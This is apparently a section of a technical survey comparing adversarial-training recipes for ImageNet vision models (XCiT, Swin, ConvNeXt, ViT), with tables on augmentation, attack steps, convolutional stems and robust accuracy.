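ConvNeXt-T failed with heavy augmentation even when ε rose gradually, but with the light recipe it beat every transformer of its size. PoolFormer's ℓ∞ gain was too small to count as evidence, and its ℓ∞ run kept the old weight decay because a value of 0.5 made training collapse. In normal training, by contrast, all four networks had 1 to 2 points higher clean accuracy with heavy augmentation and small weight decay.

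This time the ViT-S did not collapse under constant heavy augmentation, perhaps because its learning rate rose over 10 epochs instead of 5. With the light recipe it reached 37.9%, which is 2.4 points above the figure Bai and colleagues published for gradual augmentation, but only 1.3 points above the one Singh and colleagues measured for Bai's network on the *RobustBench* images. Light augmentation was therefore at least as good as a gradual increase, but its lead was small, and the larger weight decay may account for some of it.

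### Larger networks and the limits of one attack step

Debenedetti and colleagues used the same recipe for two larger XCiTs. Training on 64 TPUv4 cores took 19.5 hours for XCiT-S12, 33 for XCiT-M12 and 39 for XCiT-L12.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Attack steps in training | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 29 | 1 | 71.6 | 44.4 |
| XCiT-S12 | 26 | 1 | 72.3 | 41.8 |
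| XCiT-M12 | 46 | 1 | 74.0 | 45.2 |
| XCiT-L12 | 104 | 1 | not listed | 43.8 |
| XCiT-L12 | 104 | 2 | 73.8 | 47.6 |

All of these beat the 38.1% reached by the Wide-ResNet-50-2, the previous leader on *RobustBench*. With normal training, the three XCiTs reached 80.4%, 81.7% and 82.7% clean accuracy, so adversarial training lowered it by about 8 to 9 points.

With one attack step in training, XCiT-L12 was less robust than the much smaller XCiT-M12. Its accuracy was lower under APGD with the cross-entropy loss (46.1% against 47.6%), but slightly higher under 10-step PGD (52.2% against 51.5%), which was too weak to reveal the problem. A second attack step in training raised the AutoAttack accuracy of XCiT-L12 from 43.8% to 47.6%. The failure was far milder than catastrophic overfitting, but it also came from relying on a single step. The recipe keeps the checkpoint with the best FGSM accuracy,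 which cannot detect such a problem. Since XCiT-M12 was trained with only one attack step, the 2.4-point lead of the two-step XCiT-L12 reflects the stronger attack as well as the larger network.

One attack step was also too weak at a budget of 8/255, where XCiT-S12 showed strong label leaking. With two steps, the three XCiTs reached 25.0%, 26.6% and 28.7% robust accuracy at that budget, against 19.7% for the ResNet-50 of Salman and colleagues.

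### Why light augmentation won

One of two explanations Debenedetti and colleagues offer is that adversarial perturbations already regularize the network and make its task harder. Resisting attacks takes extra capacity, and blending, pasting together and distorting the images uses more of it without a matching benefit on test images. Lack of capacity cannot be the full explanation, because Singh and colleagues later trained ConvNeXt-T successfully with heavy augmentation by starting from normally trained weights.

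The other explanation concerns the attack. A one-step attack is useful in training only if it comes close to the worst perturbation in the budget. To measure how close, Debenedetti and colleagues compared the loss after k steps of PGD with the loss after 200 steps:

$$d_k=\frac{L(\theta,x+\delta_k,y)-L(\theta,x+\delta_{200},y)}{L(\theta,x+\delta_{200},y)}$$

If one step raises the loss to 1.8 and 200 steps raise it to 2.0, then d₁ is −0.1. A value near zero means the short attack is almost as strong as the long one. The 200-step attack is a reasonable reference because, on sample images, the loss stopped rising after about 100 steps and 20 random starts gave nearly the same result.

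They computed this measure every 10 epochs on the 50,000 validation images. Throughout training, one-step attacks were closer to full strength on the XCiT-S12 with the light recipe than on the GELU ResNet-50, and ConvNeXt-T showed the same pattern. On an XCiT-S12 trained with heavy augmentation and an ε warm-up, one-step attacks were extremely ineffective, even compared with the ResNet. That network was therefore trained on much weaker adversarial examples than its perturbation budget allowed.

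This resembles what Tramèr and colleagues found in Inception v3, where single-step adversarial training produced a network on which single-step attacks no longer worked. It is also consistent with the large gain in robust accuracy at unchanged clean accuracy. But the two XCiTs differed in weight decay as well as augmentation, and the measurements show only that effective attacks were correlated with robustness. They do not explain why heavily augmented images would make the loss harder to increase in one step.

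### Weakening the attack early in training

Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, also made the first epochs easier, but by interfering with the attack. They chose their basic settings on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (ten easy-to-separate ImageNet classes) at a budget of 8/255. Starting from normally trained weights raised AutoAttack accuracy by about 16 points on average. Clipping the weight gradients to a maximum norm of 1 was essential for plain transformers. Without it, ViT-B's gradients exploded and its accuracy stayed at chance level (10%).

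Some of their findings contradict those of the other two papers. SGD worked better than AdamW. CutMix and Mixup improved the robustness of ViT-B on CIFAR-10, though RandAugment reduced it. The different datasets and starting weights probably explain part of the disagreement.

Their first addition, attention random dropping, changes how the attack computes its gradient. Each transformer block adds the output of its attention layer A to its input z, so that z′ = A(z) + z. The gradient of the loss then flows back along two routes, through the attention layer and through the shortcut around it. Mo and colleagues multiply the attention route by a random switch u:

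$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z'}\left(u\,\frac{\partial A}{\partial z}+1\right)$$

The switch is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise, independently for each block. When it is 0, the attack does not account for how the attention layer responds to a change in the image, so the perturbation is weaker. The forward pass and the weight update do not change. The probability p falls linearly from 1 to 0 over a fixed number of warm-up epochs, after which the attack is ordinary PGD.

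The second addition, perturbation random masking, erases the perturbation on randomly chosen patches before each attack step:

$$\delta'=M\delta,\qquad \delta\leftarrow\Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta'+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta'}L(\theta,x+\delta',y))\big)$$

The mask M is zero on a share k of the patches, and k also falls from 1 to 0 during the warm-up. With a step size α of 2/255 and a budget of 4/255, even a five-step attack leaves perturbations of only about 2/255 when k is close to 1, because nearly every patch loses its earlier changes at each step. The method starts with smaller perturbations, much like the ε warm-up in the XCiT recipe, but the perturbations on some patches can reach full strength before those on others.

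On ImageNet, Mo and colleagues trained for only 10 epochs with 5-step PGD, which took 60 units of compute. The table gives accuracy in percent at 4/255.

| Network | Attack in training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Ordinary PGD | 62.3 | 28.8 |
| ViT-B | With both additions | 69.1 | 34.6 |
| Swin-B | Ordinary PGD | 73.3 | 37.9 |
| Swin-B | With both additions | 74.4 | 38.6 |

The ViT-B gained 5.8 points and the Swin-B only 0.7, and the paper gives no error bars. The ViT-B's large gain may partly reflect how little training it had received. On CIFAR-10, where the networks trained for 40 epochs, the same two additions raised ViT-B's AutoAttack accuracy by 1.0 point and Swin-B's by 0.6. The Swin-B reached 38.6%, well below the 41.8% of the much smaller XCiT-S12, which was adversarially trained with nearly four times as much compute.

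### The EasyRobust Swin models

Swin performed much better with a longer schedule. In September 2022, Alibaba released 16 adversarially trained models with EasyRobust, its open-source toolkit for robust vision, and reported accuracies under AutoAttack of 47.4% for a Swin-B and 46.8% for the smaller Swin-S. No paper described the training, but the developers told Debenedetti and colleagues by e-mail that the Swin models had trained for 300 epochs. They had used the same light augmentation as XCiT, plus random lighting noise, without the ε warm-up or the larger weight decay.

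The Swin-B matches XCiT-L12 at 47.6%, with fewer parameters (88 million against 104 million), but was trained for almost three times as many epochs. Its result supports light augmentation only indirectly, because the release included no Swin trained with heavy augmentation.

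## Swin and ConvNeXt trained for 300 epochs with Mixup: the ARES-Bench models

Adversarially trained transformers can do well with heavy augmentation, although the XCiT results had suggested otherwise. In October 2022, a month after the XCiT paper, Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal at DeepMind trained a ViT-B this way and beat XCiT-L12 by about 6 points. Liu and colleagues then trained Swin and ConvNeXt networks with Mixup and three-step attacks, and their best network reached 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. Both groups trained for 300 epochs, compared with 110 for the XCiTs.

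### A ViT-B with heavy augmentation

*Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* describes the DeepMind group's ViT-B. The group started from an existing recipe for normal training, which used RandAugment, Mixup, CutMix, AdamW, a weight decay of 0.3 and batches of 4,096 images. To this it added a PGD attack with two steps of 2.5/255. The run took 300 × 3 = 900 units of compute, about four times as much as XCiT-S12.

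The group reported 76.9% clean accuracy, and 54.2% under AutoAttack combined with another targeted attack. Singh and colleagues list the same network at 76.6% clean and 53.5% robust accuracy on the *RobustBench* images, where XCiT-L12 has 47.6% robust accuracy. Rebuffi and colleagues concluded that large models still benefit from heavy augmentation in adversarial training. But they did not train the ViT-B with light augmentation, so the longer schedule could account for some or all of the gain.

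Singh and colleagues suggest that 300 epochs helped because the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, could rise more slowly. Early in training, the gradients of a randomly initialized network are unreliable, and attacked, blended and distorted images are especially hard to learn from. Large updates at that stage can leave the network stuck at chance accuracy. The ViT-B's learning rate rose over 20 epochs, compared with 10 in the XCiT recipe and 5 in Bai and colleagues' collapsed run.

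The number of attack steps may matter as much as the warm-up. In a related experiment, the DeepMind group trained the same ViT-B on clean and adversarial images together. Its robust accuracy was 0% with either of two one-step attacks, 49.9% with two steps and 50.3% with five. The transformers of Liu and colleagues trained successfully with three attack steps and heavy augmentation even though their learning rate rose over only 5 epochs, so a slow warm-up is not always necessary.

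A ViT processes one extra learned vector, the classification token, alongside the image patches. When the ViT-B was trained on those mixed batches with a single token for both clean and adversarial images, it had 82.4% clean accuracy but no robustness. With a separate token for each kind of image, which added only 768 parameters to 86 million, it reached 83.6% clean accuracy using the clean token and 49.9% robust accuracy using the adversarial one. Training on adversarial images alone still gave the best robustness, 56.2% under the same 40-step PGD attack.

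Rebuffi and colleagues also revisited group normalization, which had let Xie and Yuille mix clean and adversarial images without losing robustness. Their ResNet-50 with group normalization and no separate parameters lost nearly all of its robustness. They attribute the different result to their untargeted attack, which is stronger than the targeted one in the earlier study.

### The ARES-Bench recipe

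Liu and colleagues built ARES-Bench, a benchmark of 55 ImageNet classifiers, and did the adversarial training for 12 of them. They used the same attack that Salman and colleagues had used on ResNets, PGD with three steps of size 2ε/3. At ε = 4/255, each step changes a color value by about 2.7 brightness levels.

The Swin, ViT and ConvNeXt networks were trained with AdamW in batches of 512 images. The learning rate rose to 0.0005 over 5 epochs and then fell along a cosine curve. Augmentation used color jitter, RandAugment, Mixup and Random Erasing, but not CutMix. A full run took 300 epochs × 4 = 1,200 units of compute, more than five times as much as XCiT-S12 needed.

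The recipe also used label smoothing and an exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights. Label smoothing makes the training target less certain. With a smoothing value of 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the target for the correct class falls from 1 to 0.9001, and each wrong class gets 0.0001. EMA keeps a second copy of the weights, w̃, and updates it after every training step t:

$$\tilde w_t=\beta\,\tilde w_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,w_t$$

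With β = 0.9998, the copy averages over roughly the last 5,000 updates, or two epochs, which smooths out fluctuations between batches. The averaged copy is the final network.

### What each addition contributed

Liu and colleagues tested these additions on a Swin-S, adding them one at a time. The table gives accuracy in percent at 4/255.

| Training | Clean | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
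| No additions | 73.9 | 50.3 | 48.7 |
| + RandAugment | 74.5 | 52.0 | 49.7 |
| + Mixup | 76.4 | 56.8 | 54.9 |
| + label smoothing | 76.9 | 57.9 | 55.4 |
| + EMA | 76.6 | 58.4 | 55.6 |

Mixup contributed 5.2 of the 6.9 points gained under AutoAttack. The study did not test it without RandAugment, so its effect on its own is unknown. Random Erasing was part of the general settings and does not appear in the comparison, so it was probably active in every run.

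These scores all come from the same 1,000 images, so a difference of 0.1 points is a single image. A score near 55% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Comparing two networks on the same images is more precise, because only the images that exactly one of them classifies correctly under attack affect the difference. With d such images, the standard error of the difference is about √d/10 points. Liu and colleagues do not report d, but 100 such images would give a standard error of 1.0 point and 200 would give 1.4.

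The gain from Mixup is well above that level. The gains from RandAugment (ten images), label smoothing (five) and EMA (two) are too small to trust. Differences between training runs add uncertainty, and the paper gives only one result per setting.

Liu and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to reduced overfitting. Adversarially trained networks easily overfit to the attack patterns used in training, and augmentation makes this harder. They argue that label smoothing also prevents overconfident predictions. Overfitting could also explain why Mixup helped here but not in the XCiT search. Most networks in that search had 3 million parameters, while Swin-S has about 50 million and trained for 300 epochs, so it had more capacity and time to overfit. Another possible cause is that the XCiT search used a one-step attack, which loses much of its strength on heavily augmented images. No experiment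 has separated these causes.

Weight decay lowered the Swin-S's score, whereas it had helped in the XCiT recipe. With RandAugment, Mixup and label smoothing but no EMA, the Swin-S scored 55.4% without weight decay, 54.7% with 0.01, 54.4% with 0.05 and 53.7% with 0.1. The total drop of 17 images is borderline, but the steady decline makes a real effect more likely. Liu and colleagues think that augmentation and modern components already prevent overfitting, so strong weight decay only limits what the network can learn. This fits with what Debenedetti and colleagues suggest, that weight decay helped XCiT by replacing the regularization lost when heavy augmentation was removed.

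The same setting may not suit every architecture. Liu and colleagues' ViT-B, trained without weight decay, reached 49.7%, about 4 points below the DeepMind ViT-B, even though it was trained against an attack with one more step. The DeepMind recipe used a weight decay of 0.3, but it also used CutMix and larger batches, so weight decay may not explain the gap.

### Starting from pretrained weights

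Liu and colleagues also tested whether weights from other kinds of training would give adversarial training a better start. They tried three sources:

- ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of 14 million labeled images in about 21,000 classes.
- SimMIM, a method that hides parts of each image and trains the network to fill them in, without labels.
- CLIP, which trains an image network and a text network together to match pictures with their captions. Only the image network served as a starting point.

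None of the three had included adversarial training. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Network | Starting weights | Clean | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | Random | 76.6 | 60.2 | 57.3 |
| Swin-B | ImageNet-21K | 77.5 | 59.2 | 57.4 |
| Swin-B | SimMIM | 77.2 | 59.1 | 55.9 |
| ViT-B | Random | 74.7 | 52.2 | 49.7 |
| ViT-B | CLIP | 69.0 | 46.3 | 42.8 |

The network that started from ImageNet-21K weights classified one more image correctly under AutoAttack than the network trained from random weights, and ten fewer under PGD, so the pretrained weights made no measurable difference to final robustness. However, after 100 epochs it was about as robust as the other network was after all 300, which would save two-thirds of the adversarial training. Liu and colleagues conclude that the larger dataset had taught the network useful features. They also saw signs of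 forgetting, as clean accuracy fell at first and only partly recovered.

SimMIM brought no such speedup. The pretrained network's robust accuracy during training stayed close to that of the randomly initialized network, and Liu and colleagues infer that SimMIM's features do not help adversarial training. The final 1.4-point deficit amounts to 14 images, too few to show that SimMIM did harm.

The 6.9-point loss with CLIP is too large for the choice of images to explain. Liu and colleagues judged from the training curves that the network was largely relearning its features. They attribute this to CLIP's reliance on text, since the image network has to adapt once the text network is gone, but they did not test this explanation. A learning rate chosen for randomly initialized weights can also overwrite pretrained ones, and they report no CLIP run with a lower rate.

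None of these runs started from a network trained normally on ImageNet's own 1,000 classes, which Singh and colleagues later found to help considerably.

### The large Swin and ConvNeXt models

The table shows 11 of the 12 networks, with accuracy in percent on the 1,000 images.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25 | 67.0 | 34.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 45 | 71.0 | 42.2 |
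| ResNet-152 | 60 | 72.4 | 46.7 |
| ViT-S | 22 | 70.7 | 43.7 |
| ViT-B | 87 | 74.7 | 49.7 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 50 | 77.3 | 54.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 | 77.2 | 56.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 | 78.8 | 60.1 |
| Swin-S | 50 | 76.6 | 55.6 |
| Swin-B | 88 | 76.6 | 57.3 |
| Swin-L | 197 | 79.7 | 62.3 |

On the same images, XCiT-L12 scored 49.6% and the feature-denoising ResNet-152 of 2018 scored 41.0%. Swin-L was 12.7 points more robust than XCiT-L12, with about twice as many parameters. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) later raised the ℓ∞ record by 11.4 points with a giant ViT and web images.

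*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) re-tested ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L on the same 1,000 images and confirmed the published scores. This rules out a mistake in running the attacks but does not reduce the uncertainty from the small sample.

Liu and colleagues write that ImageNet-21K weights let them reach the best robustness with larger models and a manageable amount of compute, which suggests that the two largest networks, Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, started from those weights. Pretraining on the 14 million extra images may therefore account for part of the gain from B to L (5.0 points for Swin and 3.3 for ConvNeXt), although it did not help Swin-B.

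The improvement was much smaller for perturbations not used in training. Singh and colleagues tested Swin-B and XCiT-L12 on the *RobustBench* images. Swin-B led by 56.2% to 47.6% under the ℓ∞ attacks used in training. It was slightly behind under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 2, at 47.9% against 49.4%, and the two were nearly level under ℓ1 attacks with a budget of 75, at 23.9% and 23.7%.

### Modern design or attention

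Swin uses attention and ConvNeXt does not, but Swin leads by only 1.3 points at size S, 0.5 at size B and 2.2 at size L, and no single gap is large enough to be conclusive. The ViT-B, which relies on attention throughout, is less robust than the smaller ConvNeXt-S. Liu and colleagues conclude that modern design matters more than attention, and they name three features: an input layer that cuts the image into patches, larger convolution kernels, and fewer activation and normalization layers. But elsewhere in the paper they credit Swin's success to its combination of attention and staged reduction in resolution.

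The results support the claim that a network can be highly robust without attention. They are weaker evidence that the three design features improve robustness, because the main comparison is with ResNets that were trained differently. The ResNets used SGD for 95 epochs, or 380 units of compute instead of 1,200. Standard ResNets also use ReLU, while ConvNeXt and Swin use the smooth GELU. Bai and colleagues had gained 9 points under AutoAttack on a ResNet-50 just by switching from ReLU to GELU.

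Liu and colleagues also examined whether the kind of image detail that networks use could explain their robustness. They filtered out fine detail and measured how much of it each network needed to classify an image correctly. Adversarial training lowered this measure from 32.1 to 22.8 for ResNet-50 and from 24.9 to 20.8 for Swin-L, so the adversarially trained networks depend more on coarse shapes. But the measure does not explain how the architectures rank in robustness. XCiT-L12, at 25.7, needs more fine detail than the adversarially trained ResNet-50 but is about 15 points more robust.

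Settling the question would require changing one design feature at a time under identical training. Singh and colleagues did this for the input layer, and most of their networks became more robust when small convolutions replaced the patches.

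## Convolutional stems and pretrained starting weights: the ConvNeXt and ViT recipe of 2023

The XCiT recipe dropped heavy augmentation because small networks did badly with it. The ViT-B and Swin models that did well with it trained for 300 epochs. In 2023, Singh and colleagues found that a small ConvNeXt can benefit from heavy augmentation within 50 epochs if adversarial training starts from the weights of a normally trained network. They also replaced the input layer, which cuts the image into patches, with a few small convolutions. With both changes and longer training, ConvNeXt-T reached 50.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 44.4% under the XCiT recipe.

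Most of the experiments used three networks, each with 22 to 29 million parameters: ConvNeXt-T, ViT-S and Isotropic ConvNeXt-S. The design of Isotropic ConvNeXt-S lies between those of the other two. Like a ViT, it cuts the image into 16×16-pixel patches and keeps the number of tokens fixed, but it mixes the tokens with convolutions. Unless noted otherwise, training used two steps of APGD at 4/255, and the robust accuracies come from AutoAttack on the 5,000 *RobustBench* images.

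### From one large step to several small ones

The PatchStem of a ViT is a single convolution that moves 16 pixels at a time, reducing a 224×224 image to a 14×14 grid. In *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better*, Xiao and colleagues (2021) suspected that this layer makes ViTs hard to train. They replaced it with a stack of 3×3 convolutions and removed one transformer block to keep the total computation about the same. In normal training, the modified ViTs converged faster, worked with either SGD or AdamW, and gained 1 to 2 points of accuracy. Adversarial training is harder than normal training, so Singh and colleagues tested whether the same change also helps there.

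The ConvStem for ViT-S has four 3×3 convolutions with a stride of 2. Each one halves the width and height, from 224 to 112, 56, 28 and 14, and they output 48, 96, 192 and 384 channels. Layer normalization and a GELU follow each convolution. The ConvStem adds 8.1% to the network's computation and 3.3% to its parameters.

ConvNeXt needed a different design because its patches are only 4×4 pixels, so the stem can halve the resolution only twice. Its ConvStem has two 3×3 convolutions with a stride of 2 and increases ConvNeXt-T's computation by 2.9% and its parameter count by 0.1%.

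Singh and colleagues chose this version after comparing several stems on ConvNeXt-T. The new stems started from random weights and the rest of the network from pretrained ones. The table gives robust accuracy in percent. The ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, with budgets of 2 and 75, were not used in training.

| Stem | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 with stride 4 (PatchStem) | 46.5 | 38.1 | 14.9 |
| 7×7 with stride 4 | 46.6 | 38.4 | 17.6 |
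| 7×7, then 3×3, both with stride 2 | 47.6 | 38.8 | 18.7 |
| 5×5, then 3×3, both with stride 2 | 47.4 | 44.2 | 21.2 |
| 3×3, then 3×3, both with stride 2 | 46.2 | 47.8 | 27.7 |

The 7×7 filters in the second row overlap, unlike the patches, but the overlap made little difference. Splitting the reduction into two steps also improved robustness to ℓ2 attacks only slightly unless the first filter was made smaller too. The last two designs performed almost equally once their stems had also gone through normal training, so Singh and colleagues chose the one that needed less compute.

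Small filters cannot be the whole explanation, because a similar search on ViT-S gave a different result. A stem with two 7×7 convolutions, each with a stride of 4, had nearly the same accuracy under ℓ2 attacks as the stem with four 3×3 convolutions (46.2% against 46.3%). It was more accurate under ℓ1 attacks (32.3% against 27.0%) and less accurate under ℓ∞ attacks (40.3% against 43.3%). Singh and colleagues consider it an open question why the ConvStem helps so much against unseen attacks.

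Two other studies compared stems on ResNet-50, whose standard stem is already convolutional. *Robust Principles* (2023) found that a convolutional stem with later downsampling made the network significantly more robust than a patch stem did, and attributed this to the convolutional stem's smaller stride and overlapping filters. The patch stem still beat the standard ResNet stem. In *RobArch* (2023), a patch stem also improved ResNet-50, but slightly less than moving a downsampling step deeper into the network did.

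### Preparing the starting weights

For networks with a PatchStem, adversarial training started from weights that anyone can download. Most came from timm, a software library of pretrained image models, and all came from normal training on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. No such weights existed for the ConvStem versions, so Singh and colleagues made them in three steps:

1. Copy the public weights into every layer after the stem, and give the stem random weights.
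2. Train the whole network normally, with heavy augmentation, for 100 epochs (50 for the larger networks).
3. Keep the checkpoint with the best clean accuracy as the starting point for adversarial training.

The resulting networks came within about a point of the public models' clean accuracy.

The ConvStem networks had more normal training than the PatchStem networks, which could have given them an unfair advantage. The stem searches help to rule this out for ViT-S, because they skipped the extra training. Even with a random stem, the ConvStem raised the ViT-S from 39.2% to 43.3% under ℓ∞ attacks. For ConvNeXt-T, the large ℓ2 and ℓ1 gains also appeared without the extra training, but the ℓ∞ gain did not. The PatchStem scored 46.5% under ℓ∞ attacks, while the ConvStem scored 46.2% from a random stem and 47.5% after normal training, so its one-point lead may come from the additional epochs.

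The preparation also takes compute that comparisons of adversarial training leave out. A 50-epoch adversarial run with two attack steps takes as much compute as 150 epochs of normal training. The preparation adds another 100 epochs of normal training, not counting the compute used to produce the public weights.

### Adding the parts one at a time

The table shows robust accuracy in percent under ℓ∞ attacks as Singh and colleagues changed the training. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above. Basic augmentation means random crops only, which is lighter than the augmentation in the XCiT recipe.

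| Training | ConvNeXt-T, PatchStem | ConvNeXt-T, ConvStem | ViT-S, PatchStem | ViT-S, ConvStem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, basic augmentation, 50 epochs | 37.1 | 37.6 | 31.8 | 34.4 |
| + clean initialization | 41.6 | 42.2 | 39.1 | 44.3 |
| + heavy augmentation | 46.5 | 47.5 | 39.2 | 44.0 |
| 300 epochs instead of 50 | 48.6 | 49.5 | 44.0 | 48.1 |

Clean initialization raised robust accuracy by 9.9 points for the ViT-S with ConvStem and by 4.6 points for the ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem. It also raised clean accuracy, from 62.8% to 71.2% for the ViT-S and from 64.2% to 69.1% for the ConvNeXt-T. Singh and colleagues argue that a network with a low loss on clean images gets through the first stages of adversarial training more easily. These gains come from 50-epoch runs, and a longer run from random weights might catch up, as happened when Liu and colleagues trained Swin-B for 300 epochs.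 Starting weights from the larger ImageNet-21K dataset brought no further benefit, changing robust accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.2 points in three tests.

Heavy augmentation added 5.3 points to the ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem, but light augmentation alone gave more than half of that gain. Singh and colleagues trained the same network with the light augmentation of the XCiT recipe, and it reached 45.3%, so RandAugment, Mixup, CutMix and Random Erasing together contributed about 2.2 points. The heavy setting also included label smoothing and an averaged copy of the weights, but neither had much effect on robustness.

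This gain required clean initialization. When Singh and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt from random weights with heavy augmentation, the run failed, as it had for Debenedetti and colleagues.

The ViT-S with ConvStem behaved differently. After 50 epochs, its robust accuracy was 44.3% with basic augmentation, 43.6% with light and 44.0% with heavy, and these differences are too small to rank the three. Training with heavy augmentation for 300 epochs raised robust accuracy to 48.1%. Isotropic ConvNeXt-S with ConvStem followed the same pattern, with 41.8% without heavy augmentation, 42.1% with it and 45.9% when training with it was extended to 300 epochs. That network has no attention, so the slow response to augmentation may be due more to the fixed number of tokens than to attention. Singh and colleagues conclude that such networks need longer training to benefit from heavy augmentation. But they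 report no 300-epoch run with basic augmentation, so longer training might have helped just as much without heavy augmentation.

The XCiT recipe's weight decay does not carry over. Singh and colleagues used 0.05. Raising it to the XCiT value of 0.5 lowered the score of the ViT-S with ConvStem from 44.0% to 37.2%, and that of the ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem from 47.5% to 27.5%. One possible reason is the heavy augmentation, an explanation Liu and colleagues had also suggested for Swin-S. Another is that AdamW multiplies weight decay by the learning rate, which peaked at 0.001 here, twice the XCiT value, so the same setting shrinks the weights faster.

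### Attacks of a kind not seen in training

The ConvStem made a much larger difference under ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. The table compares the two stems, with results in percent. The first three networks trained for 300 epochs and the others for 50, all with clean initialization and heavy augmentation.

| Network | ℓ∞, Patch | ℓ∞, Conv | ℓ2, Patch | ℓ2, Conv | ℓ1, Patch | ℓ1, Conv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
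| ConvNeXt-T | 48.6 | 49.5 | 38.0 | 48.4 | 14.9 | 24.5 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 44.2 | 45.9 | 36.6 | 49.2 | 14.9 | 27.9 |
| ViT-S | 44.0 | 48.1 | 37.5 | 50.4 | 15.1 | 26.7 |
| InternImage-T | 47.0 | 47.0 | 47.2 | 48.5 | 24.5 | 25.9 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 52.3 | 52.4 | 43.8 | 50.9 | 19.5 | 25.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 54.3 | 54.4 | 48.5 | 50.1 | 23.7 | 24.8 |
| ViT-B | 50.0 | 52.6 | 52.1 | 54.4 | 33.1 | 31.2 |

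InternImage, a convolutional network whose filters can adjust where they sample the image, has a ConvStem in its standard design. Singh and colleagues tested the reverse change by replacing that stem with a PatchStem, training the network normally for 50 epochs, and then training it adversarially. Accuracy stayed the same under ℓ∞ attacks but fell by 1.3 points under ℓ2 attacks and 1.4 under ℓ1 attacks. The ConvStem also did better in the other small networks, but the effect here is about a tenth as large, and a single pair of runs is weak evidence for a difference that small.

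The benefit also shrinks in larger networks. Under ℓ2 attacks, it fell from about 10 points for ConvNeXt-T to 1.6 for ConvNeXt-B, and under ℓ1 attacks, the ViT-B with ConvStem was 1.9 points worse than its PatchStem version. The networks also differ in training length and in the source of their starting weights, so size may not be the only cause.

The stem's effect on accuracy under ℓ2 attacks also depends on the training setup. With clean initialization and basic augmentation, ConvNeXt-T had 42.4% accuracy with either stem. Adding heavy augmentation lowered the PatchStem version to 38.1% and raised the ConvStem version to 47.8%, although it improved both against ℓ∞ attacks. For ViT-S, the two stems already differed by more than 12 points before heavy augmentation. Comparing stems under only one training setup could therefore greatly overstate or understate the stem's effect on ConvNeXt.

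### One, two and three attack steps

The XCiT recipe mostly used a single attack step, so the extra step might account for part of the improvement. Singh and colleagues varied the number of attack steps for the two ConvNeXts with ConvStem. The compute figures in the table cover only adversarial training.

| Network | Epochs | Attack steps | Compute (units) | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
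| ConvNeXt-T, XCiT recipe | 110 | 1 | 220 | 71.6 | 44.4 |
| ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem | 50 | 1 | 100 | 71.0 | 46.4 |
| ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem | 50 | 2 | 150 | 69.1 | 47.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem | 300 | 2 | 900 | 72.7 | 49.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem | 300 | 3 | 1,200 | 72.7 | 50.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B with ConvStem | 250 | 2 | 750 | 75.9 | 56.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B with ConvStem | 250 | 3 | 1,000 | 75.2 | 56.3 |

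With one step, the ConvNeXt-T still beat the XCiT recipe by 2 points using less than half the adversarial-training compute, although counting the 100 epochs of normal training would make the compute roughly equal. The second step added 1.1 points. The third added 0.7 points to ConvNeXt-T but only 0.14 to ConvNeXt-B, which is 7 images out of 5,000. Singh and colleagues recommend two steps as a good compromise.

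The attack used in training also had some effect. A ConvNeXt-T with PatchStem reached 46.5% robust accuracy under the training threat model when trained with two steps of APGD, and 45.4% with two steps of PGD. The PGD version had higher clean accuracy (72.8% against 71.0%) and was slightly more robust to ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks.

### ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B

At around 88 million parameters, ConvNeXt was more robust to ℓ∞ attacks, while ViT was more robust to attacks not seen in training. The table shows accuracy in percent. It includes the two networks of similar size from Liu and colleagues, which Singh and colleagues tested on the same images.

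| Network | Epochs | Attack steps | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B with ConvStem | 50 | 2 | 74.4 | 52.6 | 54.4 | 31.2 |
| ViT-B with ConvStem | 250 | 2 | 76.3 | 54.7 | 56.3 | 32.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B with ConvStem | 50 | 2 | 75.3 | 54.4 | 50.1 | 24.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B with ConvStem | 250 | 2 | 75.9 | 56.1 | 49.1 | 23.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B with ConvStem | 250 | 3 | 75.2 | 56.3 | 49.4 | 23.6 |
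| ConvNeXt-B, Liu and colleagues | 300 | 3 | 76.0 | 55.8 | 44.7 | 21.2 |
| Swin-B, Liu and colleagues | 300 | 3 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 47.9 | 23.9 |

After 250 epochs of training with two attack steps, the ConvNeXt-B led the ViT-B by 1.5 points under ℓ∞ attacks but trailed it by 7.2 points under ℓ2 and 8.7 under ℓ1. Singh and colleagues think neither architecture is clearly better, though they consider ConvNeXt much easier to train at small sizes.

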